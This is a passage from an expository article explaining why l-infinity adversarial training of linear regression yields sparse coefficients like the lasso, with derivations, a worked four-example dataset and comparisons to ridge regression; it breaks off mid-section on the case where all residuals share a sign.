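# Why l-infinity adversarial training makes linear models sparse, and how it compares with the lasso

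## Linear regression, the lasso and training on perturbed inputs

Adversarial training fits a predictive model to stay accurate when someone tampers slightly with its inputs. Researchers use it mostly on neural networks. In linear regression, when the tampering can change every input feature by up to a fixed amount, adversarial training unexpectedly tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero, so the model ignores those features. The lasso is a statistical method designed to do this, and the two methods are closely similar but not identical.

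### Fitting a linear model

Suppose there are n training examples, each with p numerical features and one numerical output. In the Diabetes dataset, a standard test case for the lasso, the examples are 442 patients. The ten features are age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, and the output measures how far the disease had progressed a year later. A linear model predicts the output of example i as a weighted sum of its features:

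β·xᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + βₚxᵢₚ

The weights β are the coefficients. The residual rᵢ = yᵢ − β·xᵢ is the observed output minus the prediction, and the squared loss on that example is rᵢ². Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the average squared loss, (1/n)·Σrᵢ². (Analysts usually shift the features and the output to have mean zero first, so that the model needs no constant term.)

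Least squares works well when examples greatly outnumber features and the features are not too strongly correlated. Otherwise it tends to overfit, meaning that it fits noise in the training data and does worse on new examples than its training error suggests. Hoerl and Kennard (1970) showed in *Ridge Regression* that the expected squared distance between the least-squares coefficients and the true ones equals the noise variance times the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of XᵀX, where X is the table of features with one row per example. Two features that nearly duplicate each other produce an eigenvalue close to zero, which makes one term of the sum very large. In practice, this leads to large coefficients that make no physical sense.

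When features outnumber examples, least squares does not have a unique solution, as Ding (2024) explains in *Linear Model and Extensions*. For example, suppose the data is a single example with features (1, 2) and output 2. The coefficients (2, 0) fit it exactly, and so do (0, 1), (0.4, 0.8) and infinitely many others. The squared loss is zero for all of them, so minimizing it does not single one out. A model with more features than examples is called overparameterized, and one with fewer is called underparameterized. Adversarial training behaves differently in these two regimes.

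### Ridge regression and the lasso

The usual remedy in both regimes is to add a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients. Hoerl and Kennard's version, ridge regression, minimizes

(1/n)·Σrᵢ² + λ‖β‖₂²

where ‖β‖₂² is the sum of the squared coefficients and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero. This introduces some bias and reduces the variance, and Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive amount of shrinkage always gives a smaller expected squared error in the coefficients than least squares does. Their theorem guarantees only that a good value exists. The range in which they locate it depends on the true coefficients, which the analyst does not know.

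Ridge regression keeps every feature in the model, however, and a model with dozens of small non-zero coefficients is hard to interpret. That was the complaint of Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, which introduced the "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". The lasso minimizes the squared residuals subject to a cap on the l1 norm ‖β‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. An equivalent form turns the cap into a penalty:

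(1/n)·Σrᵢ² + λ‖β‖₁

The lasso differs from ridge regression only in penalizing the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares, but this has a large effect on the fitted coefficients. Tibshirani applied the lasso to data from men with prostate cancer, using eight clinical measures as features. Only three had non-zero coefficients: the logarithm of cancer volume, the logarithm of prostate weight, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. A search for the best subset of features found the same three.

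Both penalties apply the same rule to every coefficient, so the fitted model depends on the units of the features. Measuring a length in metres rather than millimetres makes its coefficient a thousand times larger, which increases the penalty. Analysts therefore normally rescale the features to a common spread before fitting.

### Why absolute values give exact zeros

One coefficient is enough to see the difference. Suppose there is a single feature, scaled so that (1/n)·Σxᵢ² = 1, and let b = (1/n)·Σxᵢyᵢ, which is the least-squares coefficient. Expanding the square shows that the average squared loss equals (β − b)² plus a constant. Ridge regression therefore minimizes (β − b)² + λβ², and setting the derivative to zero gives

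β = b / (1 + λ)

Ridge regression divides the coefficient b by a finite constant, so the result is zero only if b was already zero.

The lasso minimizes (β − b)² + λ|β| instead. Take b positive and ask whether it pays to move β from zero up to some tiny value ε. The squared term falls by about 2bε, while the penalty rises by λε. Both changes are proportional to ε, so the comparison comes down to 2b against λ. If b is at most λ/2, the move does not pay and the best coefficient is exactly zero. If b is larger, the minimum lies where the slope 2(β − b) + λ vanishes, at β = b − λ/2. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative b, and the two cases combine into the soft-thresholding formula:

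β = sign(b)·max(|b| − λ/2, 0)

The lasso can set a coefficient exactly to zero because |β| has a kink there, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1. A coefficient leaves zero only if doing so reduces the loss faster than it raises the penalty. The squared penalty in ridge regression has zero slope at zero, so a small step ε adds only λε² to the penalty, which is less than the gain of 2bε when ε is small enough. Ridge regression therefore gives even a very weak feature a small nonzero coefficient.

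With λ = 1, ridge regression shrinks b = 0.3 to 0.15 and b = 2 to 1, while the lasso shrinks them to 0 and 1.5. The lasso shrinks the small coefficient more and the large one less because it subtracts a fixed amount, stopping at zero, whereas ridge regression reduces every coefficient by the same proportion. The lasso therefore removes weak coefficients and leaves strong ones comparatively intact.

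The threshold λ/2 depends on how the objective is scaled. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) also has λ/2, whereas Ding and Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, multiply the squared term by one half and obtain a threshold of λ. The methods are identical, but a value of λ from one text must be converted before it is used with another text's scaling.

With several features, the same rule applies to one coefficient at a time. Coordinate descent, a standard algorithm for the lasso, holds the other coefficients fixed, subtracts their contribution from the output, computes the least-squares coefficient of feature j on the remainder, and soft-thresholds it. It cycles through the features until the coefficients stop changing. A feature drops out when it explains too little of what the other features leave unexplained, so a dropped feature may still be related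 to the output.

Tibshirani also gave a geometric explanation for the case of two coefficients. The lasso constraint |β₁| + |β₂| ≤ t describes a diamond with its corners on the axes, while the ridge constraint β₁² + β₂² ≤ t describes a disc, which has no corners. The curves of equal squared loss are ellipses around the least-squares solution, and the constrained solution is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the region. On the diamond this often happens at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. The ellipse can also touch the diamond along an edge, leaving both coefficients nonzero, so the l1 norm encourages zeros without guaranteeing them.

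The single example with features (1, 2) and output 2 shows the same contrast. Among the exact fits, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest sum of squares and uses both features, while (0, 1) has the smallest l1 norm and uses only the second.

### Training on perturbed inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model's error as large as possible. Such changes can make otherwise excellent neural networks fail badly. Researchers first speculated that this happened because the networks are highly nonlinear, but they later dropped that explanation because purely linear models have the same weakness (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*).

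What counts as "small" needs a definition. Write Δ for the list of changes to the p features of one example, and δ for the perturbation radius. Two definitions are common:

- Under an l-infinity budget, every feature may change by at most δ, so |Δⱼ| ≤ δ for each j. The permitted changes form a box.
- Under an l2 budget, the overall length of the change is at most δ, so √(ΣΔⱼ²) ≤ δ. The permitted changes form a ball.

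The difference grows with the number of features. With 100 features and δ = 0.1, an l-infinity adversary can shift every feature by 0.1, because changing one feature does not reduce how much the others can change. An l2 adversary with the same radius can shift one feature by 0.1 and no others, or shift all 100 by 0.01 each. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) describes the l-infinity norm as the standard choice in adversarial training.

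Adversarial training puts the adversary inside the fitting procedure. For linear regression with an l-infinity budget, the problem is to find the coefficients that solve

minimize over β: (1/n)·Σᵢ max over ‖Δᵢ‖∞ ≤ δ of (yᵢ − β·(xᵢ + Δᵢ))²

where ‖Δᵢ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any feature of example i. It is easiest to read from the inside out. For any given coefficients, the adversary looks at each training example separately and finds the permitted perturbation that makes its squared loss as large as possible. The output yᵢ stays as it was. Averaging these worst-case losses gives the model's score, and training looks for the coefficients with the lowest score. This makes it a min-max problem: the learner minimizes a quantity that the adversary has already maximized. At δ = 0 the adversary can do nothing and ordinary least squares returns.

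For example, suppose there is one feature with x = 1, y = 2 and a coefficient of 1.5. The prediction is 1.5 and the residual is 0.5. With δ = 0.1, the adversary increases the loss most by lowering x to 0.9, which reduces the prediction to 1.35 and raises the residual to 0.65. The squared loss rises from 0.25 to about 0.42.

For a neural network, the inner maximum is hard to compute, and in practice one can only approximate it. This is the main reason for studying linear models, where the maximum has an exact formula involving the l1 norm of the coefficients. The training problem is then convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and one can prove theorems about its solutions.

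### The puzzle

The training problem is designed for robustness. As stated, it contains a squared loss and a box of permitted perturbations, with no penalty or cap on the coefficients and no term favoring the use of few features. Yet when Ribeiro and colleagues solved it on the Diabetes data for 200 values of δ, the plotted coefficient curves looked very much like those of the lasso as λ varies, including the exact zeros. With an l2 budget, the curves resembled those of ridge regression instead.

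A plot from one dataset can show a resemblance but can't explain it, and in 2022 an explanation was hard to find in print. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that they "were unable to find a clear reference" for the sparsity, although several researchers they corresponded with seemed to expect it intuitively. The nearest precedent they cited was a concluding remark by Xing and colleagues, who had noticed the similarity to the lasso but had not explored it in detail. The effect is now routinely cited. For instance, *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) presents adversarial training of linear models as an alternative to the lasso and other sparsity-inducing methods.

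Adversarial training can be interpreted in three ways. It can be seen as a lasso whose penalty depends on the data as well as on δ. It can also be seen as a form of robust regression, which fits a model assuming that the table of features is uncertain. Under this interpretation, it most resembles the square-root lasso, a variant whose loss is the root of the mean squared residual. Finally, it can be seen as a distinct method, because its objective does not split into a loss plus a separate penalty.

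The follow-up paper *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that adversarial training's solutions coincide with the lasso's under certain conditions, derives the link to robust regression, and concludes that adversarial training departs from the usual loss-plus-penalty form. These three results are compatible because two objectives can differ in form and still have the same minimizer on some data.

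## Why a per-feature perturbation budget produces exact zeros

The zeros come from the inner maximum of the training problem, which one can solve by hand when the model is linear.

### The worst case in closed form

Take one training example with features x, output y and residual r = y − β·x. If the adversary adds Δ to the features, the residual becomes

y − β·(x + Δ) = r − β·Δ

The adversary picks p separate changes, but they affect the loss only through a single number, the shift β·Δ = β₁Δ₁ + … + βₚΔₚ in the prediction. Under an l-infinity budget, each Δⱼ can lie anywhere between −δ and δ regardless of the others, so each term βⱼΔⱼ can lie anywhere between −δ|βⱼ| and δ|βⱼ|. Adding up the terms, the adversary can shift the prediction in either direction by any amount up to

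δ|β₁| + δ|β₂| + … + δ|βₚ| = δ‖β‖₁

The direction depends on the residual. If r is positive, the prediction is too low, and the adversary does most damage by lowering it further. To do this it moves every feature by the full δ against the sign of its coefficient: down where the coefficient is positive, up where it is negative. If r is negative, the prediction is too high, and the adversary moves every feature by δ in the opposite direction. In both cases the absolute residual grows from |r| to |r| + δ‖β‖₁, and therefore

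max over |Δⱼ| ≤ δ of (y − β·(x + Δ))² = (|r| + δ‖β‖₁)²

With a residual of 0.5, a coefficient of 1.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.65, which matches the earlier one-feature example.

Averaging over the training examples turns the min-max problem into a plain minimization:

minimize over β: (1/n)·Σ(|rᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁)²

As Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues (2026) note in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, the difference from the lasso is that the norm penalty is inside the square.

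The l1 norm appears because the budget applies to each feature separately. Suppose a model has 100 features, each with a coefficient of 0.01. With δ = 0.1, an l-infinity adversary can move every feature by 0.1 and shift the prediction by 0.1, the same shift it could cause in a model with a single coefficient of 1. Spreading the weight over many features therefore gives no protection, whereas it does help against an l2 adversary, which has to divide its budget among the features. An l2 adversary can shift the prediction by at most δ‖β‖₂, which is 0.01 for the spread-out model and 0.1 for the concentrated one.

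The same calculation explains why the elaborate attacks used on neural networks are unnecessary here. The fast gradient sign method moves each input feature by δ in whichever direction increases the loss, using the slope at the original input. For a neural network this is only an approximation, since the slope changes as the input moves. For a linear model under an l-infinity budget, *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* shows that this single step finds the exact worst case, so methods that take many smaller steps can't improve on it.

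### Earlier versions and the general theorem

The formula is older than the work on sparsity. Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) credit it to an earlier article by Ribeiro and Schön. That article's proof uses Hölder's inequality, which for this budget gives |β·Δ| ≤ ‖β‖₁·‖Δ‖∞, and then constructs a perturbation that makes the two sides equal. Xing, Song and Cheng had a version for Gaussian data in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020), and Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani had one for l2 budgets. Goodfellow and colleagues published an equivalent result for classification in 2015.

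Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) state the result for any norm. If the adversary's budget is ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ, the worst-case squared loss is (|r| + δ‖β‖\*)². The dual norm ‖β‖\* is the largest change β·v in the prediction that a perturbation v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1 can cause. The dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm, and the l2 norm is its own dual.

The same paper also extends the result to other losses. Let L be any convex function of the prediction (the theorem adds a mild continuity condition). Then

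max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ of L(β·(x + Δ)) = the larger of L(β·x + δ‖β‖\*) and L(β·x − δ‖β‖\*)

This holds because the adversary can move the prediction anywhere in an interval around β·x, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. For regression losses that grow with the absolute residual, the worse end is the one further from y, so |r| becomes |r| + δ‖β‖\* in the theorem. For classification losses such as the logistic loss, the same norm also appears inside the loss.

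For the absolute loss |r|, the worst case under an l-infinity budget of δ is |r| + δ‖β‖₁. Averaging over the data gives the mean absolute residual plus δ‖β‖₁, which is an ordinary loss plus an l1 penalty. The squared loss does not separate this way, because squaring |r| + δ‖β‖₁ also produces the cross term 2δ|r|‖β‖₁.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* applies a related dual-norm argument to two-layer networks, where the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs replace β.

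### When a coefficient is exactly zero

To find which coefficients are zero, let aᵢ = |rᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁ be the worst-case absolute residual on example i, so the objective is the average of aᵢ². Let sᵢ be the sign of rᵢ (+1 or −1), and assume for now that no residual is zero.

Suppose βⱼ = 0, and consider raising it to a tiny positive value ε while holding the other coefficients fixed. This changes each aᵢ in two ways:

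- The prediction changes by εxᵢⱼ, so |rᵢ| changes by −εsᵢxᵢⱼ. The fit improves on examples where the feature has the same sign as the residual and worsens on the others.
- The l1 norm rises by ε, so the adversary can shift every prediction by a further δε.

A small change in aᵢ changes aᵢ² by about 2aᵢ times as much. The objective therefore changes by about

(2ε/n)·(δΣaᵢ − Σaᵢsᵢxᵢⱼ)

Raising βⱼ fails to reduce the objective if Σaᵢsᵢxᵢⱼ is at most δΣaᵢ. Lowering βⱼ below zero reverses the sign of the first sum but still costs δΣaᵢ, since the l1 norm rises either way. Putting the two directions together gives the zero condition:

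|Σaᵢsᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ δΣaᵢ

For a nonzero coefficient βⱼ, the gain and the cost must balance, so Σaᵢsᵢxᵢⱼ equals δΣaᵢ if βⱼ is positive and −δΣaᵢ if it is negative.

When these conditions hold, no small step can lower the objective, and because the objective is convex, the point is a global minimum. Ribeiro and colleagues express the same calculation with subgradients. At a kink, where a function has no single slope, the subgradients are all the slopes from the left-hand slope to the right-hand slope, and a convex function is at its minimum where zero is one of them.

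Dividing both sides of the zero condition by Σaᵢ makes it easier to interpret. The left side becomes the absolute value of a weighted average of sᵢxᵢⱼ, which measures how well feature j agrees with the signs of the residuals. Examples with a larger worst-case residual get more weight. The right side becomes δ, the most the adversary can change each feature. So a feature gets a coefficient of exactly zero when the absolute value of its average agreement with the residual signs is no larger than δ.

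The lasso has a similar condition. Under the scaling used here, a lasso coefficient is zero when

|Σrᵢxᵢⱼ|/n ≤ λ/2

Since rᵢ = |rᵢ|sᵢ, the lasso also adds up the agreements sᵢxᵢⱼ, but it weights them by |rᵢ|, whereas adversarial training weights them by |rᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁. The extra term is the same for every example, so it makes the adversarial weights more even. If two examples have residuals of 10 and 0.1, the lasso gives the first 100 times as much weight as the second. With δ‖β‖₁ = 1, the adversarial weights are 11 and 1.1, a ratio of 10.

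The thresholds also differ, since the lasso's is a fixed number, whereas adversarial training's is δΣaᵢ, which depends on how well the model fits. For the same δ, larger residuals give a higher threshold.

All features share the same δ, so the result depends on their units, and rescaling them first helps, as it does for the lasso. Another option is to give each feature its own radius δⱼ. The same derivation then holds with δ₁|β₁| + … + δₚ|βₚ| in place of δ‖β‖₁, and each feature has its own threshold.

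If some residual rᵢ is zero, |rᵢ| also has a kink, and sᵢ can take any value between −1 and 1. The coefficients are then optimal if some choice of those values satisfies all the conditions at once. This matters when the model fits the training data exactly.

### The radius at which every coefficient vanishes

The zero condition also gives the radius at which the whole model collapses to zero. At β = 0, the model predicts zero for every example. The residuals are the outputs themselves, so aᵢ = |yᵢ| and aᵢsᵢ = yᵢ. The condition becomes |Σyᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ δΣ|yᵢ|, and it has to hold for every feature. The zero model is therefore optimal exactly when

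δ ≥ maxⱼ |Σᵢxᵢⱼyᵢ| / Σᵢ|yᵢ| = ‖Xᵀy‖∞ / ‖y‖₁

Ribeiro and colleagues prove this for a general budget, where the numerator uses the norm that defines the budget. The corresponding value for the lasso, λ = 2‖Xᵀy‖∞/n, also contains ‖Xᵀy‖∞ but is not divided by the size of the outputs.

The ratio ‖Xᵀy‖∞/‖y‖₁ is a weighted average of feature values, up to signs, so it cannot exceed the largest absolute entry in X. This bound makes sense because an adversary with that radius could cancel any feature value in the data. Usually a much smaller radius is enough, since a typical feature has the same sign as the output on some examples and the opposite sign on others.

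Vävinggren and colleagues derive the same kind of threshold for principal component analysis, which compresses many features into a few weighted combinations of them. One step of their algorithm fits sparse weights to each component by adversarial regression. The component takes the place of y, and all the weights become zero once δ reaches the corresponding ratio. They stress that they want sparsity, not protection against outliers.

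### A worked example

We can solve the training problem by hand for a dataset with four examples and two features. The last four columns of the table describe the solution at δ = 0.2, which we derive below.

| Example | x₁ | x₂ | y | Residual r | Weight a | Sign s | a·s·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 3 | 3.5 | + | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | − | 2.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −4.5 | −2 | 2.5 | − | −2.5 |
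| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | + | −1.5 |

Both features and the output have mean zero, and the features are uncorrelated, so each least-squares coefficient is the average of xᵢⱼyᵢ. This gives 12/4 = 3 for the first feature and 2/4 = 0.5 for the second. The least-squares predictions are 3.5, 2.5, −2.5 and −3.5, and the residuals are 2, −2, −2 and 2.

Suppose an adversary with δ = 0.2 attacks this least-squares model. On example 1 the prediction is too low, so the adversary lowers both features, from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.8). The prediction falls to 2.8 and the residual grows to 2.7. On example 2 the prediction is too high, so the adversary raises both features, from (1, −1) to (1.2, −0.8). The prediction rises to 3.2 and the residual becomes −2.7. Examples 3 and 4 work out the same way, so the worst-case loss is 2.7² = 7.29 on all four.

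To find the coefficients that minimize the worst-case loss, start with radii small enough that the residuals keep their signs (+, −, −, +). Two simplifications follow:

- Each feature agrees with these signs on two examples and disagrees on the other two. The common part of the weights, δ‖β‖₁, therefore cancels from Σaᵢsᵢxᵢⱼ and leaves Σrᵢxᵢⱼ. This equals 4(3 − β₁) for the first feature and 4(0.5 − β₂) for the second.
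- The absolute residuals always add up to 8, because whatever one example gains another loses. Hence Σaᵢ = 8 + 4δ‖β‖₁.

While both coefficients are positive, the balance condition Σaᵢsᵢxᵢⱼ = δΣaᵢ becomes

3 − β₁ = 0.5 − β₂ = δ(2 + δ‖β‖₁)

Both coefficients fall below their least-squares values by the same amount, as they would under soft-thresholding. Adding the two equations and solving for the norm gives ‖β‖₁ = (3.5 − 4δ)/(1 + 2δ²).

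At δ = 0.1, the norm is 3.1/1.02, or about 3.04. Each coefficient falls by about 0.23, so the solution is about (2.77, 0.27). At δ = 0.2, the norm is 2.7/1.08 = 2.5. Each coefficient falls by exactly 0.5, so the solution is (2.5, 0).

The table confirms the second result. With coefficients (2.5, 0), the predictions are 2.5, 2.5, −2.5 and −2.5, and the residuals are 3, −2, −2 and 1. Adding δ‖β‖₁ = 0.5 to their absolute values gives weights of 3.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 10. The last column adds up to 2, so the second feature's average agreement with the residual signs is 2/10 = 0.2. This is exactly δ, so the zero condition holds with equality, and δ = 0.2 is the smallest radius at which the second coefficient is zero. (The lasso reaches the same solution at λ = 1.)

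The new coefficients fit the original data slightly worse than least squares, with a mean squared residual of 4.5 instead of 4, but they reduce the worst-case loss from 7.29 to 6.75.

At smaller radii the second coefficient cannot be zero. Forcing it to zero at δ = 0.1 gives a best first coefficient of about 2.77 and an average agreement for the second feature of about 0.22. The agreement is more than twice the radius, so using the feature reduces the worst-case loss. At larger radii the coefficient stays at zero. At δ = 0.3, for example, the solution is about (2.20, 0), and the agreement is about 0.19, well below the radius.

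The first coefficient stays nonzero until δ reaches ‖Xᵀy‖∞/‖y‖₁ = 12/12 = 1. Every feature value is 1 or −1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1, and the first feature reaches this maximum because it has the same sign as the output on all four examples. An adversary with δ = 1 can set that feature to zero on every example, which removes all its information.

The first coefficient is 0.5 just below δ = 1 and then drops straight to zero. When β₂ = 0 and β₁ is between 0 and 0.5, the worst-case residual on example i is |yᵢ| − (1 − δ)β₁. As long as δ is below 1, increasing β₁ reduces this residual on every example, so the best β₁ is never below 0.5. The drop depends on the unusually regular data, but it shows that the regularization path of adversarial training can be discontinuous.

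### An l2 budget gives no individual zeros

Replacing the per-feature budget with a bound δ on the perturbation's ℓ₂ norm changes the objective to the average of (|rᵢ| + δ‖β‖₂)². The adversary still finds the worst case and the norm is still inside the square, but individual coefficients no longer tend to become exactly zero.

To see why, suppose again that βⱼ = 0 while some other coefficient is not, and raise βⱼ to ε. The l1 norm would rise by ε, but the l2 norm rises by only about ε²/(2‖β‖₂), which is negligible for small ε. The cost that kept the coefficient at zero has gone. With no zero residuals, βⱼ = 0 is now optimal only if

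Σaᵢsᵢxᵢⱼ = 0

where aᵢ now contains ‖β‖₂ in place of ‖β‖₁. The l-infinity condition allows a whole range of values for this sum, and the l2 condition allows only one. Real data will almost never satisfy it exactly.

In the four-point example, an l2 budget with δ = 0.2 gives coefficients of about (2.51, 0.42). The first coefficient is almost the same as under the l-infinity budget, but the second is well above zero. Both are about 84% of their least-squares values, so the l2 budget shrinks them in proportion, as ridge regression would.

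Training against an l2 adversary keeps the second feature even when that adversary is at least as strong as the l-infinity one on every example. The l2 ball of radius 0.2 fits inside the box, but a ball of radius 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28, contains the whole box. Training against this larger ball still gives weights of about (2.26, 0.38).

The l2 norm has a kink at β = 0, where all coefficients are zero, so an l2 budget can remove all features at once. This happens at δ = ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₁, or about 1.01 in the example. On the Diabetes data, Ribeiro and colleagues saw all ten coefficients drop to zero together at a radius of about 0.3 under l2 adversarial training, whereas the ridge coefficients decayed slowly as the penalty grew.

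The large-sample theory of Xing, Song and Cheng supports this. In their linear model, the most robust coefficients have the same form as ridge regression coefficients, (C + κI)⁻¹Cθ₀, where θ₀ is the vector of true coefficients, C is the covariance matrix of the features, I is the identity matrix and κ is a non-negative number. Even if most entries of θ₀ are zero, the robust coefficients may not be sparse, because correlations between features can give irrelevant features nonzero weight. To get the benefits of sparsity, Xing, Song and Cheng added a lasso penalty to the adversarial loss and tested the combination on neural networks under l2 attacks.

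Adversarial training with an l-infinity budget can produce exact zeros without an added penalty. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) studies the estimator as the number of examples n grows and the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If a coefficient's true value is zero, the limiting distribution of its estimate can put positive probability on exactly zero. The paper presents this as an advantage over other kinds of perturbation. The limiting distribution loses this property if the radius shrinks faster or more slowly than 1/√n.

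### Random noise in the same box gives ridge regression

The box alone does not produce zeros either. Suppose that, instead of an adversary, chance picks the perturbation, with each Δⱼ drawn independently and uniformly between −δ and δ. Expanding the square gives

(r − β·Δ)² = r² − 2r(β·Δ) + (β·Δ)²

On average the middle term is zero, because a random shift is as likely to reduce the residual as to enlarge it. In the last term, the products of different Δⱼ also average to zero, leaving Σβⱼ² times the average of Δⱼ². For a uniform variable between −δ and δ, that average is δ²/3. The expected loss is therefore

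r² + (δ²/3)‖β‖₂²

which is the ridge objective with λ = δ²/3.

Bertsimas and Ma (2024) prove this in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty* by integrating the squared loss over every table of perturbations in the box. Their penalty is n times larger because they sum the squared residuals instead of averaging them. They also obtain ridge regression for several other symmetric sets of perturbations, and only the strength of the penalty changes. The equivalence fails for sets that are not symmetric around zero, because the middle term no longer averages to zero. The link between noise and ridge penalties goes back at least to a 1995 paper by Bishop on training neural networks with noisy inputs.

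Uniform noise is milder than an adversary that always uses the full δ, but size does not explain why the noise produces only a ridge penalty. Suppose every feature moves by exactly δ, as it does under attack, but in a direction chosen by a fair coin flip. The average of Δⱼ² is then δ², so the penalty becomes δ²‖β‖₂², which is three times stronger but still a ridge penalty. The difference comes from coordination. With 100 features and equal coefficients c, an adversary chooses the directions so that all the movements add up, which shifts the prediction by 100cδ. Random movements mostly cancel, so the typical shift is only 10cδ. In general, the adversary's shift is δ‖β‖₁ and the typical random shift is δ‖β‖₂.

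The table shows the fitted coefficients for the four-point example under each kind of perturbation.

| Perturbation of the inputs | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None (least squares) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Random, uniform in the box, δ = 0.2 | 2.96 | 0.49 |
| Random corner of the box, δ = 0.2 | 2.88 | 0.48 |
| Worst case in an l2 ball, δ = 0.2 | 2.51 | 0.42 |
| Worst case in an l2 ball, δ = 0.28 | 2.26 | 0.38 |
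| Worst case in the box, δ = 0.2 | 2.5 | 0 |

Stronger uniform noise still leaves both coefficients nonzero. At δ = 1, where an l-infinity adversary removes both features, the coefficients under noise are 2.25 and 0.375. Removing the second feature while keeping the first requires both the box, which lets every feature move by the full δ, and an adversary that coordinates the movements.

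## The case for reading it as a lasso with a data-dependent penalty

The adversarial objective has the l1 norm inside the square, whereas the lasso adds it outside. Multiplying out the square brings the two closer together:

(1/n)·Σ(|rᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁)² = (1/n)·Σrᵢ² + 2δ·MAE·‖β‖₁ + δ²‖β‖₁²

Here MAE is the mean absolute residual, (1/n)·Σ|rᵢ|. The mean squared residual is the lasso's loss, and the cross term, 2δ·MAE·‖β‖₁, looks like the lasso's penalty with λ = 2δ·MAE. The remaining term, δ²‖β‖₁², matters little when δ is small because it scales with δ². In the four-point example at δ = 0.2, where the solution is (2.5, 0), the terms are 4.5, 2 and 0.25, which add up to the worst-case loss of 6.75.

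Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, wrote out the same expansion. They treated δ²‖β‖₁² as negligible when the radius shrinks as the number of examples grows, and they took the similarity to the lasso as a hint that the prediction error of adversarial training might fall as fast as the lasso's.

The cross term is an instance of a general rule that a small perturbation raises any smooth loss by at most about δ times the dual norm of its slope with respect to the inputs. For the squared loss, the slope with respect to feature j is −2rβⱼ, so the absolute slopes add up to 2|r|·‖β‖₁. Averaging over the examples gives 2·MAE·‖β‖₁. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* proves that the error in this approximation shrinks faster than δ. In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical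 Learning*, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) obtained a similar slope penalty for an adversary that shifts the whole distribution of the data by a limited amount.

However, unlike λ, the weight 2δ·MAE changes with the coefficients, because they determine the residuals and therefore the MAE. The training objective includes this effect. The accuracy of the comparison with the lasso depends on how much the MAE varies near the solution.

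### When the match is exact

The balance condition for nonzero coefficients and the zero condition for the others fit into a single equation:

(1/n)·Xᵀr + (δ‖β‖₁/n)·Xᵀs = δ(MAE + δ‖β‖₁)·w

Here r lists the residuals and s lists their signs, so entry j of Xᵀs is Σsᵢxᵢⱼ. Entry j of w is the sign of βⱼ if that coefficient is nonzero, and can be any number from −1 to 1 if it is zero. The lasso's equation is shorter:

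(1/n)·Xᵀr = (λ/2)·w

If Xᵀs = 0, the extra term on the left disappears and the two equations are the same, with

λ = 2δ(MAE + δ‖β‖₁)

Both objectives are convex, so any coefficients that satisfy the lasso's equation minimize the lasso objective. The adversarial solution is therefore exactly a lasso solution.

This is the core of Theorem 6 in Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), which also assumes that no residual is zero, so that every sign is well defined. The theorem takes a slightly longer route. It shows that the adversarial solution minimizes

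(1/n)·Σrᵢ² + (δ‖β‖₁ + (1/n)·Σsᵢyᵢ)²

with the signs held fixed at their values for that solution. The coefficients affect the second part only through their l1 norm. Minimizing the sum therefore gives the smallest mean squared residual under some cap on the l1 norm, which is Tibshirani's original form of the lasso. The theorem covers other norms too, and an l2 budget leads to ridge regression in the same way.

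The four-point example meets the condition at δ = 0.2, because each feature agrees with the residual signs on exactly half of the examples. The MAE is 2 and the l1 norm is 2.5, which gives

λ = 2 × 0.2 × (2 + 0.2 × 2.5) = 1

This is the λ at which the lasso also gives (2.5, 0). The rougher value λ = 2δ·MAE = 0.8 gives (2.6, 0.1), which keeps the second feature. Even at this fairly small radius, the δ²‖β‖₁² term determines whether the second coefficient is zero.

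When Xᵀs = 0, the MAE is constant near the solution, because a small increase in βⱼ changes it at the rate −(1/n)·Σsᵢxᵢⱼ, which is zero for every j. In the four-point example, the MAE stays at 2 as long as the residual signs do not change.

The MAE is a convex function of the coefficients, so it is flat only at its minimum. This requirement therefore means that the adversarial solution would have to minimize the MAE as well as the worst-case loss. On real measurements, the sums Σsᵢxᵢⱼ are almost never all exactly zero unless something about the data forces them to be.

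### Residuals that all have the same sign

For example, if the features have mean zero, the terms in each entry of Xᵀs cancel when all the residuals are positive. Every sᵢ is then 1, so entry j is the sum of feature j over the data points, which is zero.

Proposition 4 in Ribeiro and colleagues uses this special case. It assumes that the features have mean zero, that the outputs are positive, and that the coefficients are small enough to satisfy

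‖β‖₁ ≤ minᵢ |yᵢ| / ‖xᵢ‖∞

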